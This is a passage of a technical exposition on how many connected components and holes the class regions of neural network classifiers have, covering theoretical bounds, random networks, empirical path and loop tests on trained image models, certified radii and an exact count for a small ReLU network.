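| 3 | 6 | 4 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 1/1,024 |

A network with all 20 ReLU units in one hidden layer can produce at most 11 intervals. Its output is a sum of 20 functions with one bend each, so its graph has at most 20 bends and 21 straight pieces. At each end of a class interval, a straight piece comes down to 1/2, which each piece can do only once. A class with m intervals has at least 2m − 2 such ends, since the leftmost and rightmost intervals may go on forever. So 2m − 2 is at most 21, and m is at most 11. By the same calculation, a single layer needs at least 1,021 units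 to produce 512 intervals.

Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), gives the general reason. If one function has k straight pieces and another has l, their sum has at most k + l, but applying one to the result of the other can give k·l. A network adds together the outputs of units in the same layer and applies each layer to the output of the previous one.

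### Sensitivity to the weights

The tent map needs fairly precise weights, a problem that *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) examines. In the ten-layer network, multiplying the weights 2 and −4 by 0.95 in every layer reduces the number of intervals from 512 to 379, and multiplying them by 0.75 reduces it to 57. If we halve the weights, T leaves values between 0 and 1/2 unchanged and never outputs more than 1/2. The layers after the first then have no effect, so the output has a single peak of height 1/2 at every depth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that with even smaller weights, each layer only shrinks the function.

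Folding fails with small weights because each layer has to stretch the folded interval back to its full length before the next layer can fold it again. Ten layers stretch it by a factor of 1,024, so the output changes 1,024 times as fast as the input. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* therefore measures a network's size by a norm of its weights instead of by its number of units. By that measure, depth has no advantage here, because the norm needed to represent the repeated tent map grows exponentially with the number of repetitions, whatever the network's depth.

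### Bounds for several inputs

Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, extended folding to any number of inputs d. They consider a network with one output and two classes, one of which contains the inputs with an output of zero or less. Its hidden layers have n₁, …, n_L units. Every hidden layer except the last divides its units equally among the d coordinates and folds each coordinate separately. With n units, it can fold each coordinate into 2⌊n/(2d)⌋ parts, where the brackets mean rounding down. The product of these numbers is

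M = 2⌊n₁/(2d)⌋ × … × 2⌊n_{L−1}/(2d)⌋.

Together, these layers divide the unit cube into M^d small cubes and map each one onto the whole cube. The last hidden layer then forms concentric shells around one corner of the cube that alternate between the two classes. Because of the folding, copies of these shells appear throughout the original cube. The number of shells grows in proportion to n_L, so with suitable weights the number of components, β₀, is of order M^d·n_L.

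Ergen and Grillo also prove an upper limit of order (n₁ × … × n_L)^d for all choices of weights. Within each linear piece the output is affine, so the part belonging to the class lies on one side of a hyperplane. Because the piece is convex, that part is also convex and therefore connected. The class region thus can't have more components than the network has linear pieces.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra and colleagues, 2017) gives an upper bound on the number of linear pieces. With two inputs, a layer of eight units divides the plane along eight lines into at most 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 pieces. The next layer can divide each of these into at most 37 smaller pieces, and so on. This bound is usually loose, as is the one for the boxes of a decision tree.

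The following table gives order-of-magnitude values from these formulas for small networks with two inputs and eight units in each hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Components that suitable weights can produce | Upper limit for any weights | Upper limit with all units in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 50,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 2 million | 500 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 70 million | 800 |

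With four or more layers, the folding network has more components than any network with one hidden layer and the same number of units. Two hidden layers are enough to produce any number of components if they are wide enough, but at a fixed depth, the upper limit grows only as a power of the width. Ergen and Grillo also show that in a problem with many classes, all the class regions can simultaneously have exponentially many components.

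These bounds are much less informative for networks that process images. If any hidden layer before the last has fewer than 2d units, M is zero and the construction gives no components. For example, a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 800 ReLU units is wide enough for disconnected regions but too narrow for this construction. Each of its 1,600 hidden units is either on or off, which allows up to 2^1,600 linear pieces, so the formulas allow any number of components between one and about 10^482.

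Ergen and Grillo prove that their construction tolerates small changes in the weights, so the networks with many components are not isolated exceptions. But the tolerance can be very small. In the ten-layer tent network, shrinking all the weights by more than about 0.1% removes some of the 512 intervals.

Bianchini and Scarselli (2014) studied networks with sigmoid-like activation functions and measured the complexity of a class region by the sum of its Betti numbers, which is the number of components plus the number of holes of each dimension. They showed that this sum can be exponentially larger in deep networks than in networks with one hidden layer. But a sum of 100 could mean 100 components, or one component with 99 holes. In *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology* (2018), Guss and Salakhutdinov experimented with ReLU networks and conjectured an exponential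 gap for the number of components alone. Ergen and Grillo proved this conjecture with their bounds. They expect their lower bounds to hold for sigmoid-like activation functions too, but have not proved it.

Such bounds don't by themselves show what depth a dataset requires, because a class region need not have the same shape as the data, as in the earlier example of the red and blue blocks. Ergen and Grillo argue that data with exponentially many components require a deep network if the number of units is limited. But Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, points out that a flat wall is enough to separate two ring-shaped surfaces that lie side by side, however complicated each is. Beshkov's bounds concern the shape of a network's set of outputs, so they don't limit the number of components of a class region.

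### Linear pieces in random networks

The bounds on components so far concern the best or worst possible weights. Exponential growth requires weights and biases that fold the input efficiently, and the random weights a network starts training with almost never do. Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that, for random weights, the average number of linear pieces along a line is proportional to the number of units. On average, a unit in a late layer adds a roughly constant number of pieces instead of multiplying the pieces that earlier layers made.

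Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, derived a formula for the average and checked it by simulation. For inputs between −1 and 1 and one particular choice of random weights, 192 units produce these averages:

| Arrangement of the 192 units | Average number of linear pieces |
|---|---|
| one layer of 192 | 97 |
| layers of 128 and 64 | 86 |
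| three layers of 64 | 69 |

Here the deeper networks have slightly fewer pieces. With the best weights, three layers of 64 units could have up to 65³, or 274,625, pieces. An average of 69 pieces means a class has at most about 35 intervals on average, by the same argument that gave 11 intervals for 20 units.

With more inputs, the average number of linear pieces still doesn't grow exponentially with depth. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, it is at most of order (TN)^d/d! for a network with d inputs and N hidden units in total, where N > d and T is a constant that depends on the distribution of the weights. The same limit applies to the average number of components, since a class region never has more components than there are linear pieces. For two inputs the limit is restrictive, because it grows only as the square of N. For hundreds of inputs it is far too large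 to show that a typical image classifier has few components.

### Boundary size in random networks

Another way to study random networks is to measure the size of their decision boundaries, where the network's output equals a threshold u. Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* for inputs on a sphere, in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The boundary's size is a length on an ordinary sphere and a volume in higher dimensions.

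The effect of depth depends on a single number, κ′(1). A wide random layer multiplies the squared distance between two very close inputs by approximately κ′(1). The function κ maps the correlation between two inputs to the correlation between the layer's outputs for them, and κ′(1) is its slope where the inputs coincide.

With L hidden layers, Di Lillo and colleagues found an expected boundary size of

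ω · κ′(1)^(L/2) · e^(−u²/2),

where ω is the size of the sphere's equator. The exponent is L/2 because κ′(1) refers to squared distances, so the distances themselves grow by its square root in each layer. If a network pulls nearby inputs further apart, its output varies more quickly over the sphere and crosses the threshold more often.

If there are no biases, κ′(1) equals the activation function's average squared slope divided by its average squared value, both taken over standard normal inputs. ReLU's slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its average squared slope is 1/2. Its average squared value is also 1/2, so κ′(1) is 1. The same calculation gives 1 for leaky ReLU. With a threshold of zero, the expected length of a random ReLU network's boundary is therefore the length of the equator at every depth, the same as for a linear classifier without a constant term.

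Other activation functions behave very differently. Di Lillo and colleagues simulated networks with bell-shaped activation functions of different widths, and the results followed the formula when the numerical resolution was high enough. The table shows the formula's values for ten hidden layers.

| Activation function | κ′(1) | Expected boundary after ten layers, relative to a linear classifier |
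|---|---|---|
| wide bell, e^(−x²/2) | 1/3 | 1/243 |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| narrow bell, e^(−9x²/2) | 4.26 | about 1,400 |
| step from 0 to 1 | infinite | infinite, because the boundary is fractal |

A fractal boundary shows new detail at every magnification, and its dimension need not be a whole number. For the step function on an ordinary sphere, the dimension is 1.5 with one hidden layer and 1.75 with two, and it approaches 2 as the depth increases. The boundary is fractal only in the limit of infinite width, because a finite network of step units has a boundary made of finitely many flat pieces.

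### Why boundary size is not a component count

A single component can have a long boundary. *CantorNet* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and Moser, 2024) constructs an example in the unit square with a folding network. One class is the region below a curve, and each round of folding doubles the number of notches in the curve. After ten rounds, the curve has 512 notches, each reaching halfway down the square, and is more than 512 times as long as a side of the square. The region below it is still connected because the notches never reach the bottom.

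The other class, above the curve, consists of 512 separate notches if the inputs must lie in the square. If the second input can exceed 1, the notches all join above the square, and this class has one component too. The boundary within the square is the same in both cases.

Di Lillo (2025), in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, provides a quantity that does limit the expected number of components, again for very wide random networks on a sphere. Consider the region where the output is at least u. Each of its components contains a highest point, which is a local maximum of the output. The region therefore can't have more components than there are local maxima of height u or more. Di Lillo calculated how the expected number of these maxima changes with depth. On an ordinary sphere,

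- it approaches a constant if κ′(1) is less than 1
- it grows in proportion to the depth if κ′(1) equals 1
- each layer multiplies it by about κ′(1) if κ′(1) is greater than 1.

For the narrow bell, the limit on the number of components therefore grows by a factor of about 4.26 per layer. The actual number may grow more slowly, because one component can contain many maxima.

The calculation requires a smoother activation function than ReLU. In Di Lillo's simulations of ReLU networks, the number of critical points (including maxima, minima and saddle points) kept rising as the resolution increased. Di Lillo conjectures that there may be infinitely many in the infinite-width limit. If infinitely many of these are maxima above the threshold, the calculation gives no upper bound on the number of components. The upper bound based on linear pieces still applies to finite ReLU networks.

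### What training selects

Di Lillo and colleagues warn that a trained network's geometry may differ from a random one's. They mention one case, still under investigation, in which very wide ReLU networks develop fractal boundaries during training while their weights stay close to their initial values.

Trained networks don't seem to use the exponential capacity that depth provides. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), studies have found far fewer linear pieces in typical trained networks than the worst-case bounds allow. Özkan and Hirsch measured how the number of pieces changed during training, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units and data from 569 breast tumours, each described by 30 features. They counted the points along a straight line between two tumours where a hidden unit switches on or off, which normally bends the output.

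Training reduced the number of switches by 24.1% between two malignant tumours and by 22.5% between two benign ones. It increased the number between a malignant and a benign tumour by 18.6%, from about 71 to roughly 84, although these networks could have more than 4,000 switches along a line. Having fewer switches between two members of the same class gives the output fewer opportunities to cross the boundary and return. These results come from a single dataset, but each of these changes had the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and random initialisation.

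Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, counted class regions directly along such lines. They trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and drew lines between random pairs of training images. A line passed through an average of 1.13 regions before training, 3.14 after 20 passes through the data, and 3.26 after 200. About nine in ten pairs show objects from different classes, so any classifier that labels the images correctly must average at least 1.9 regions per line. The trained network therefore averaged fewer than 1.5 regions above this minimum.

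The number of regions also depended on the training settings. Increasing the learning rate (the size of each training step) or reducing the batch size (the number of images per step) led to fewer regions. Networks with fewer regions had a smaller gap between training and test error, with a correlation of 0.98 for each of three architectures.

Li and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate with a theorem about a simpler network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights. Each hidden unit switches at most once along a line, so the number of regions is at most the number of active units at the two ends plus two. More active units also increase the curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights. Researchers have observed that gradient descent tends to settle where this curvature is about 2 divided by the learning rate. A larger learning rate therefore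 permits fewer active units, and so fewer regions. The resulting limit is proportional to the number of training examples, so it is too weak to predict an average near 3.

These counts can exceed the number of components because a line can leave and re-enter a single connected class region.

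## Testing whether two inputs lie in the same component of a trained network

A straight line between two inputs can leave and re-enter a connected class region, so testing whether they share a component requires searching for a path that stays in the region but may bend.

### Searching for a path

Fawzi and colleagues use the following procedure for two inputs x₁ and x₂ of the same class:

1. Take the midpoint of x₁ and x₂. If the network assigns it to another class, add the smallest change that moves it into the class of x₁ and x₂.
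2. Draw one straight segment from x₁ to this point and another from this point to x₂.
3. Classify closely spaced points along both segments. If all of them belong to the class, the path is complete.
4. Otherwise, apply the procedure to each segment separately and join the results.

Finding the smallest change exactly is impractical for a deep network, so implementations approximate it with the kind of algorithm that creates adversarial examples.

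Fawzi and colleagues applied the procedure to CaffeNet, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested 1,000 pairs in each of three settings:

- two validation images (images not used in training) with the same predicted class
- a validation image and an adversarial example, made by altering an image of another class until CaffeNet assigned it to the first image's class
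- a validation image and an array of random pixel values, altered in the same way.

The search found a path between the two inputs in all 3,000 pairs, and the paths were nearly straight. So in these tests, an adversarial example lay in the same component as an ordinary image of its new class.

If the pairs are independent, 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts imply with 95% confidence that the share of unjoined pairs is below 0.3%. But this bound applies to the average over all classes. Each setting had only about one pair per class, so a few classes with several components could easily have gone unnoticed.

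### What success and failure prove

A search can succeed even when two inputs lie in different components, because it can miss gaps narrower than the spacing between sampled points. The ten-layer tent network described earlier is an extreme example. Its class consists of 512 intervals, each 1/1,024 wide, with centres 1/512 apart. If we start at the centre of the first interval and take steps of 1/512, all 512 sampled points belong to the class, but each lies in a different component.

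For ReLU networks, the ExactLine method from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) can replace sampling. It divides a line segment into pieces on which the network is linear, working through the layers in order. Within a piece, the weighted sum of each unit in the next layer changes at a constant rate, so a division gives the point where it crosses zero, if there is one. ExactLine makes a new cut there. If a class has the highest score at both ends of a piece, it has the highest score everywhere in between, for the same reason that the class regions of a linear classifier are convex. Checking the ends of every piece therefore checks the whole segment, apart from rounding errors.

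ExactLine also handles convolutions, batch normalisation and max-pooling. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that most units don't switch along a given line, so the calculation often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. They tested it on a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. Along one line of possible positions for the other aircraft, the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong left" and back, and ordinary sampling had missed the "strong left" stretch.

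A failed search for a path does not prove that two inputs lie in different components. In the earlier two-pixel example, the class covers all inputs with p below 0.2, p above 0.8 or q above 1.5, and this region is connected over all real inputs. If the search starts from (0.1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5), the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is outside the class. The search moves it sideways, because the nearest points of the class are 0.3 away to the left and right, while the strip above q = 1.5 is 1 away. One step later, the search still has to cross the gap from p = 0.2 to p = 0.8, and the midpoint of that gap is again (0.5, 0.5). The search repeats this step forever and never reaches the path through the strip.

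If only brightness values between 0 and 1 are valid, the strip disappears and the region has two components, but the search behaves the same way. We therefore can't tell from its failure whether a region is disconnected or is connected but has an inconvenient shape. The published procedure also has no limit on the number of rounds, so users must add one. Proving that two inputs lie in different components requires finding a complete barrier between them on which the network never predicts the class, like the lines that separated the pieces in the small ReLU and sigmoid networks. Such a proof is rarely feasible in thousands of dimensions.

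A path test also gives no information about components that contain none of the chosen inputs. In the three-tree forest, it would never have found the pocket that contains no training examples. The random arrays in the third CaffeNet setting help a little because they start far from any photograph, but the smallest change that brings a random array into a class probably leads to a large part of the class region rather than a small pocket.

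Paths may also leave the valid pixel range. A straight segment between two valid images stays within the range, because every pixel value lies between its values at the two ends. We therefore only need to check the corners of the path, including every midpoint that the search has moved. If a corner is outside the range, we can set its invalid values to the nearest valid ones and test the adjoining segments again.

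### How often straight lines stay in the class

Fawzi and colleagues also tested random weighted averages of images that CaffeNet assigned to the same class. About 80% of two-image averages stayed in the class, but averages of five or more images usually did not, so the class regions are not convex. A two-image average is only one point on the line between the images, so at most about 80% of complete lines stay in the class.

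Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested complete lines. They trained a network with 12 hidden layers to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients, which summarise an image's pattern at different scales, rather than pixels. The first hidden layer had 700 units, so the architecture allowed disconnected regions. Test accuracy was 84.05%.

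Of the lines between pairs of correctly classified ships in the test set, 89% stayed in the "ship" region. The ship with the fewest such lines had 220. Every pair of ships was joined by a path, in some cases through other ships. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concluded that the region is star-shaped.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's data do not establish that the ship region is star-like. Under the usual definition, given in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023), a set is star-like if it contains a centre from which the straight line to every other point stays in the set. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report how many direct lines the least-connected ship image has to other ship images, but they do not identify any image with direct lines to all the others. Even such an image would be a centre only for the tested images, not for the whole region.

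A region in the plane can match their results without being star-shaped. For example, the points could be spaced evenly around a circle, with the class region covering the whole plane except a disc at the circle's centre that has 17% of the circle's radius. About 89% of the straight lines between points miss the disc, and bent paths join all the points. But no point in the region can be the centre of a star shape, because the disc blocks the straight lines from it to points directly behind the disc. The region also isn't simply connected, whereas every star-shaped region is, because any loop in a star-shaped region can shrink to its centre along straight lines.

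Balasubramanian and colleagues make a narrower claim, that class regions contain a star-like part. Their algorithm starts from a photograph of, for example, a goose and moves towards one of a terrier. At each step it removes the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then makes a small correction that raises this confidence. It typically ends at an image that looks like the terrier but that the network still confidently classifies as a goose.

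The test covered about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets each. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.96 in the original class along the straight lines from the original photographs to the final images. The average was only 0.56 over the triangles between an original photograph and two of its final images. The region of high confidence is therefore shaped like a star, with many narrow arms extending from the original photograph. These results show that two inputs can lie in the same component without looking alike.

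Balasubramanian and colleagues got a different result when they drew 1,000 straight lines from photographs of a class to ordinary adversarial examples that the network assigned to that class. The median confidence in the class was high at both ends but fell almost to zero in between. This is compatible with the paths that Fawzi and colleagues found, because their search can bend a path around a region of low confidence.

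Training greatly increases the share of straight lines that stay in a class. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measured this share for lines from training images to test images with the same predicted class, using 100 test images per network:

| Network and data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| fully connected, MNIST | 46.8% | 88.9% |
| convolutional, MNIST | 35.6% | 96.3% |
| convolutional, Fashion MNIST | 32.3% | 88.5% |

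The share of unbroken lines varies widely for untrained networks. For the fully connected network, it ranged from 13% to 99.96% across different random weights and training methods, while five training runs with different random seeds all ended between 88.8% and 89.0%. A very high share before training probably means that the network assigns almost every input to one class, so a high share does not by itself show that a classifier is good.

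In networks trained on random labels, only 17% to 24% of the lines stayed in the class. This may be because the class regions are fragmented, or because they are connected but have winding shapes. Only a search for bent paths could help tell the difference.

### Low-loss paths and the percolation conjecture

In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) looked for paths along which the network remains confident. They measured confidence by the cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the class. A loss below 0.001 means a probability above 99.9%. A class always wins if its probability exceeds one half, so a path stays inside the class region if the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69) everywhere along it.

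They used GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Given two images of the same class, both with very low loss, they computed the loss at 1,000 points on the line between them and selected the point with the highest loss. They then adjusted this point to reduce its loss, allowing it to move only at right angles to the line and penalising large changes. They connected the adjusted point to each image with a straight segment and repeated the process on any segment where the loss was still too high.

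Vrabel and colleagues found a low-loss path between every pair they tested this way. Paths between real images typically needed only one adjusted point, which looked almost the same as the original mixture. Paths to adversarial examples needed more bends. The loss also typically rose higher along the straight lines to these examples, and they used this difference to detect attacks.

Vrabel and colleagues obtained a similar result for a ResNet18 with random weights. An untrained network has no natural examples of its classes, so they started from random noise and changed it until the loss was below 0.0005. After two rounds of adjustment, a four-segment path joined two such inputs with a loss below 0.001 throughout. They ran this experiment because they had a theoretical argument that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces connects such inputs even without training.

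Their argument uses percolation theory. Suppose we fill each cell of a very large grid at random with probability p. If p is small, the filled cells form isolated clusters. Above a critical value of p, one cluster extends across the whole grid. This value is about 0.59 in two dimensions and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d as the dimension d grows, because each cell has 2d neighbours through which it can join a cluster.

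For a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, Vrabel and colleagues divide the input space into cubes so small that the output changes by less than δ within each one. They label each cube with an interval of width δ that contains the network's outputs on that cube. If a chain of neighbouring cubes with the same label connects two inputs, then the inputs are joined by a path along which the output changes by at most δ.

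Suppose that the labels of different cubes are independent and each has a probability p of about δ. In high dimensions, this p is far above the critical value, and the probability that an input is cut off from the main cluster shrinks like e^(−pd). That probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for p = 0.01 and d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Vrabel and colleagues therefore conjecture that, in a randomly initialised network, a path almost always joins two random inputs with similar outputs when d is large.

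Vrabel and colleagues present this as a conjecture because the cubes' labels are not independent. The cubes have to be so small that the output barely changes within one, and the output is continuous, so neighbouring cubes nearly always have the same or overlapping labels. The researchers expect this correlation to make paths more likely.

But correlation between neighbouring cubes can also split a class region. Suppose a classifier applies the laboratory rule to the first of d inputs and ignores the others. Nearly all neighbouring cubes then have the same class, yet the abnormal region consists of two separate half-spaces, however large d is. High dimension is therefore not enough to connect a class region. A proof of the conjecture would have to show that random weights rarely produce such splits. It would not cover trained networks, for which Vrabel and colleagues only speculate that training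 favours functions that change little between similar inputs.

### Filling loops with surfaces

A path test can't detect holes, such as the disc in the example above, so it can't show that a region is simply connected. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore tested whether loops in a class region can be filled with a continuous surface that stays in the region. A loop filled this way can shrink to a point without leaving the region.

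In more than two dimensions, a pocket of another class need not prevent this. In three dimensions, for example, a loop around a ball can slip off, but a loop around an infinitely long rod cannot. The test therefore checks for obstacles like the rod, which extend in d − 2 directions in d-dimensional space, rather than for isolated pockets.

Swaminathan and Akgün take four images of one class and join them into a loop with four paths found by the search of Fawzi and colleagues. They then fill the loop as follows:

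1. Span the four images with a single patch, whose points are weighted averages of the images.
2. Classify a grid of points on the patch. If all of them belong to the class, accept the patch.
3. Otherwise, divide the patch into four. If a new corner inside the loop has the wrong class, move it into the class with a small change.
4. Repeat this for each new patch. Accept a patch without checking its interior if all four corners have the right class and no two of them differ by more than half a grey level.
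5. Stop after 14 rounds of division. If any patch is still neither accepted nor divided, the loop counts as unresolved.

The difference in step 4 is a root mean square over all pixels and colours. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a limit of half a grey level therefore allows a single colour value to change by about 194 of its 255 levels if the rest of the image stays the same.

One loop was tested for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in each of six trained networks. All 6,000 loops were filled, and none needed more than 10 rounds of division.

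| Network | Loops filled | Filled by the first patch | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,197 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The three newer networks, at the bottom of the table, needed far fewer patches. Swaminathan and Akgün do not attribute this difference to architecture, because each network had its own set of images. The number of patches also depends on details of the loop. When the researchers connected the same four images in a different order, all 800 additional loops could still be filled, but for about one class in five, the order determined whether the first patch was enough.

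The sides of the loops are also evidence of connectedness, because they join four images in every class of every network. If a class had two equally common components, four random images would all fall in the same component only one time in eight. However, Swaminathan and Akgün used the first four images that the network assigned to each class both before and after saving and reloading, so the images were not a random sample. They also had to replace invalid images in 37 loops and rerun another 24 loops whose results were missing.

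To study the effect of training, Swaminathan and Akgün used a small convolutional network and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained the network twice from different random weights and filled all 2,000 loops they tested. A network with random weights assigns almost every image to the same class, so before testing the untrained versions, they subtracted each class's average score to let more classes win on some images. They filled 877 of 1,520 loops in these networks, and the other 643 were still unfilled at the limit of 14 rounds.

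Loops were much harder to fill in the random networks, which typically needed about 7.5 times as many patches. This doesn't show that the random networks' class regions have holes, because an unresolved loop may still have a filling that the procedure didn't find. Adjusting the scores also changes the class regions, so training may not be the only cause of the difference.

Swaminathan and Akgün also ran the test on an artificial region with a known hole. The region is a ring in two of its 3,072 dimensions and unbounded in the others. The test should fail for a loop around the hole and succeed for a loop to one side of it. When the hole had a radius of 12 grey levels, 14,732 patches reached the limit for the loop around the hole, while a single patch filled the other loop. The program's success indicator was positive in both cases because it had produced a complete surface each time, so users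 of this test need to check whether any patches reached the limit.

The control also shows that the test misses small holes. With the threshold at half a grey level, the loop around the hole remained unresolved for radii of 12, 4, 1 and 0.5 grey levels, but the test wrongly accepted a filling for radii of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The smallest detectable hole may be different in a trained network, since it depends on the shape of the region and the loop.

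Even an accepted surface may contain points outside the class. Swaminathan and Akgün checked two of the Swin-T surfaces more closely and found that 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right class. The other six were all in small patches that the procedure had accepted without checking their interiors. With other thresholds, between 0.125 and 1 grey level, they filled 575 of 588 loops. In the remaining 13, the procedure failed to move a point into the class. The perfect score on ImageNet is therefore good evidence that large holes are rare around the tested images, but it does not prove that the class regions are simply connected.

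### Connecting inputs with certified radii

A stricter test replaces sampling with certified radii. The certified radius of an input is a distance within which the predicted class provably does not change, so the ball of that radius around the input lies entirely in the class region.

Let x and y be two inputs of the same class with certified radii r and s. If the distance D between them is less than r + s, they lie in the same component, because their certified balls cover the line segment between them. A point on the segment at distance t from x is in the ball around x if t < r. Otherwise, its distance from y is D − t ≤ D − r < s, so it is in the ball around y. Every point on the segment therefore has the same class.

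The test extends to chains. If each input in a sequence is closer to the next than the sum of their certified radii, the first and last inputs share a component. The inputs in between don't have to be real images. They can be points on a path that a search has already found, and the chain then proves a connection that had only been checked at sampled points. If every input in the chain has valid pixel values, the path stays within the valid range even if parts of the balls do not.

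One way to obtain a certified radius is to limit how fast the scores can change, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes the calculation. Suppose that f is positive for one class and negative for the other, and that moving an input by a distance D changes f by at most K·D, where K is called a Lipschitz bound. The predicted class cannot change unless f reaches zero, so the certified radius is |f(x)|/K. With more than two classes, the same calculation compares the predicted class with each other class, and the smallest result is the certified radius.

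In the laboratory example, f(x) = |x − 5| − 2 is positive for abnormal values, and K is 1. The values 8 and 9.5 have radii of 1 and 2.5. They are 1.5 apart, which is less than the sum of their radii, 3.5, so they share a component. The values 2 and 8 both have a radius of 1 but are 6 apart, so the test does not connect them. No chain can connect them either, because they lie in different components and valid certificates never join inputs from different components.

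If K is too high, the test needs more steps. With K = 10 instead of 1, the radii around 8 and 9.5 are only 0.1 and 0.25, and the direct test fails, but a chain through 8.2, 8.44, 8.73 and 9.08 still connects them. Multiplying the bounds of the individual layers gives a K for a deep network, but Hu and colleagues warn that the result is often so high that the certified radius is extremely small. They avoid this by designing the layers so that the product stays close to the true rate of change. They used this design to train networks of one to two billion parameters and certified ImageNet images at a Euclidean radius of 1.

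A radius of 1 is still small compared with the distance between photographs. Two ImageNet images with 150,528 colour values each, on a scale from 0 to 1, are about 78 apart if their values differ by a root mean square of 0.2. If every point on the line between them had a certified radius of 1, a chain would need 39 steps. But mixtures of two images may have much smaller radii or belong to another class, so the chain may need many more steps or a detour.

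Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and predicts the class the network outputs most often, also provides certificates. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports that 45% of a sample of ImageNet test images were correctly classified with a certified radius of at least 1, and 17% with a radius of at least 3.5. These certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, so a chain of them gives no information about the original network's class regions. They are also probabilistic. If each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 40 inputs has up to a 4% chance of including a wrong one.

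Any of these tests can sort a whole set of images into groups. Each image starts in its own group, and two groups merge whenever a path or chain connects an image in one to an image in the other. Testing every pair is unnecessary, because 999 successful connections are enough to merge 1,000 images into one group. If every connection is proven, the number of groups left at the end is an upper limit on the number of components that contain the images. The true number may be lower, since further searching might merge some of the groups.

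## Counting components exactly in small networks and on two-dimensional slices

For a small ReLU network, we can count every component in the whole input space, including those that a path test would miss. This is possible because the network has finitely many linear pieces, and its class regions have a simple shape within each one.

### The exact count

1. List the network's linear pieces.
2. Within a piece, every score is an affine function of the input. For each class, find the part of the piece where that class has the highest score.
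3. Link two parts of the same class if their pieces share a face and the class also wins somewhere on that face. A face has one dimension less than the input space, so it is an edge in the plane and a flat wall in three dimensions.
4. Count the groups of linked parts for each class.

Each part is convex and therefore connected, as in Ergen and Grillo's upper limit. Linked parts belong to the same component because a path can cross the face between them. Conversely, two parts of the same component always end up in the same group. A path within a class region has a little room around it, so it can cross only faces and avoid the corners where several pieces meet.

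Nguyen and colleagues' small ReLU network with a disconnected class 1 has two inputs and four hidden units. The first-layer units switch on at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. In the second layer, one unit is always on, and the other switches on where max{0, x₂} − max{0, x₁} exceeds 3. These thresholds divide the input plane into six pieces. The third column gives the score of class 1 minus the score of class 2, up to a positive factor.

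| Piece | Location | Score difference | Class 1 wins where |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 | everywhere |
| B | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 − x₁ | x₁ < 1 |
| C | x₁ ≤ 0, 0 < x₂ ≤ 3 | 1 − x₂ | x₂ < 1 |
| D | x₁ > 0, 0 < x₂ ≤ x₁ + 3 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ < 1 |
| E | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 3 | 2x₂ − 8 | x₂ > 4 |
| F | x₁ > 0, x₂ > x₁ + 3 | 2x₂ − 4x₁ − 8 | x₂ > 2x₁ + 4 |

Class 1 has a part in every piece. The parts in A, B, C and D surround the origin and link to one another, and the parts in E and F link along the line x₁ = 0 above x₂ = 4. These two groups don't link because the score difference is negative on the edges between them. It is −2 on the edge x₂ = 3 between C and E, and −2 − 2x₁ on the edge x₂ = x₁ + 3 between D and F. Class 1 therefore has two components. Class 2 has parts in every piece except A, and they all link together, so it has one component.

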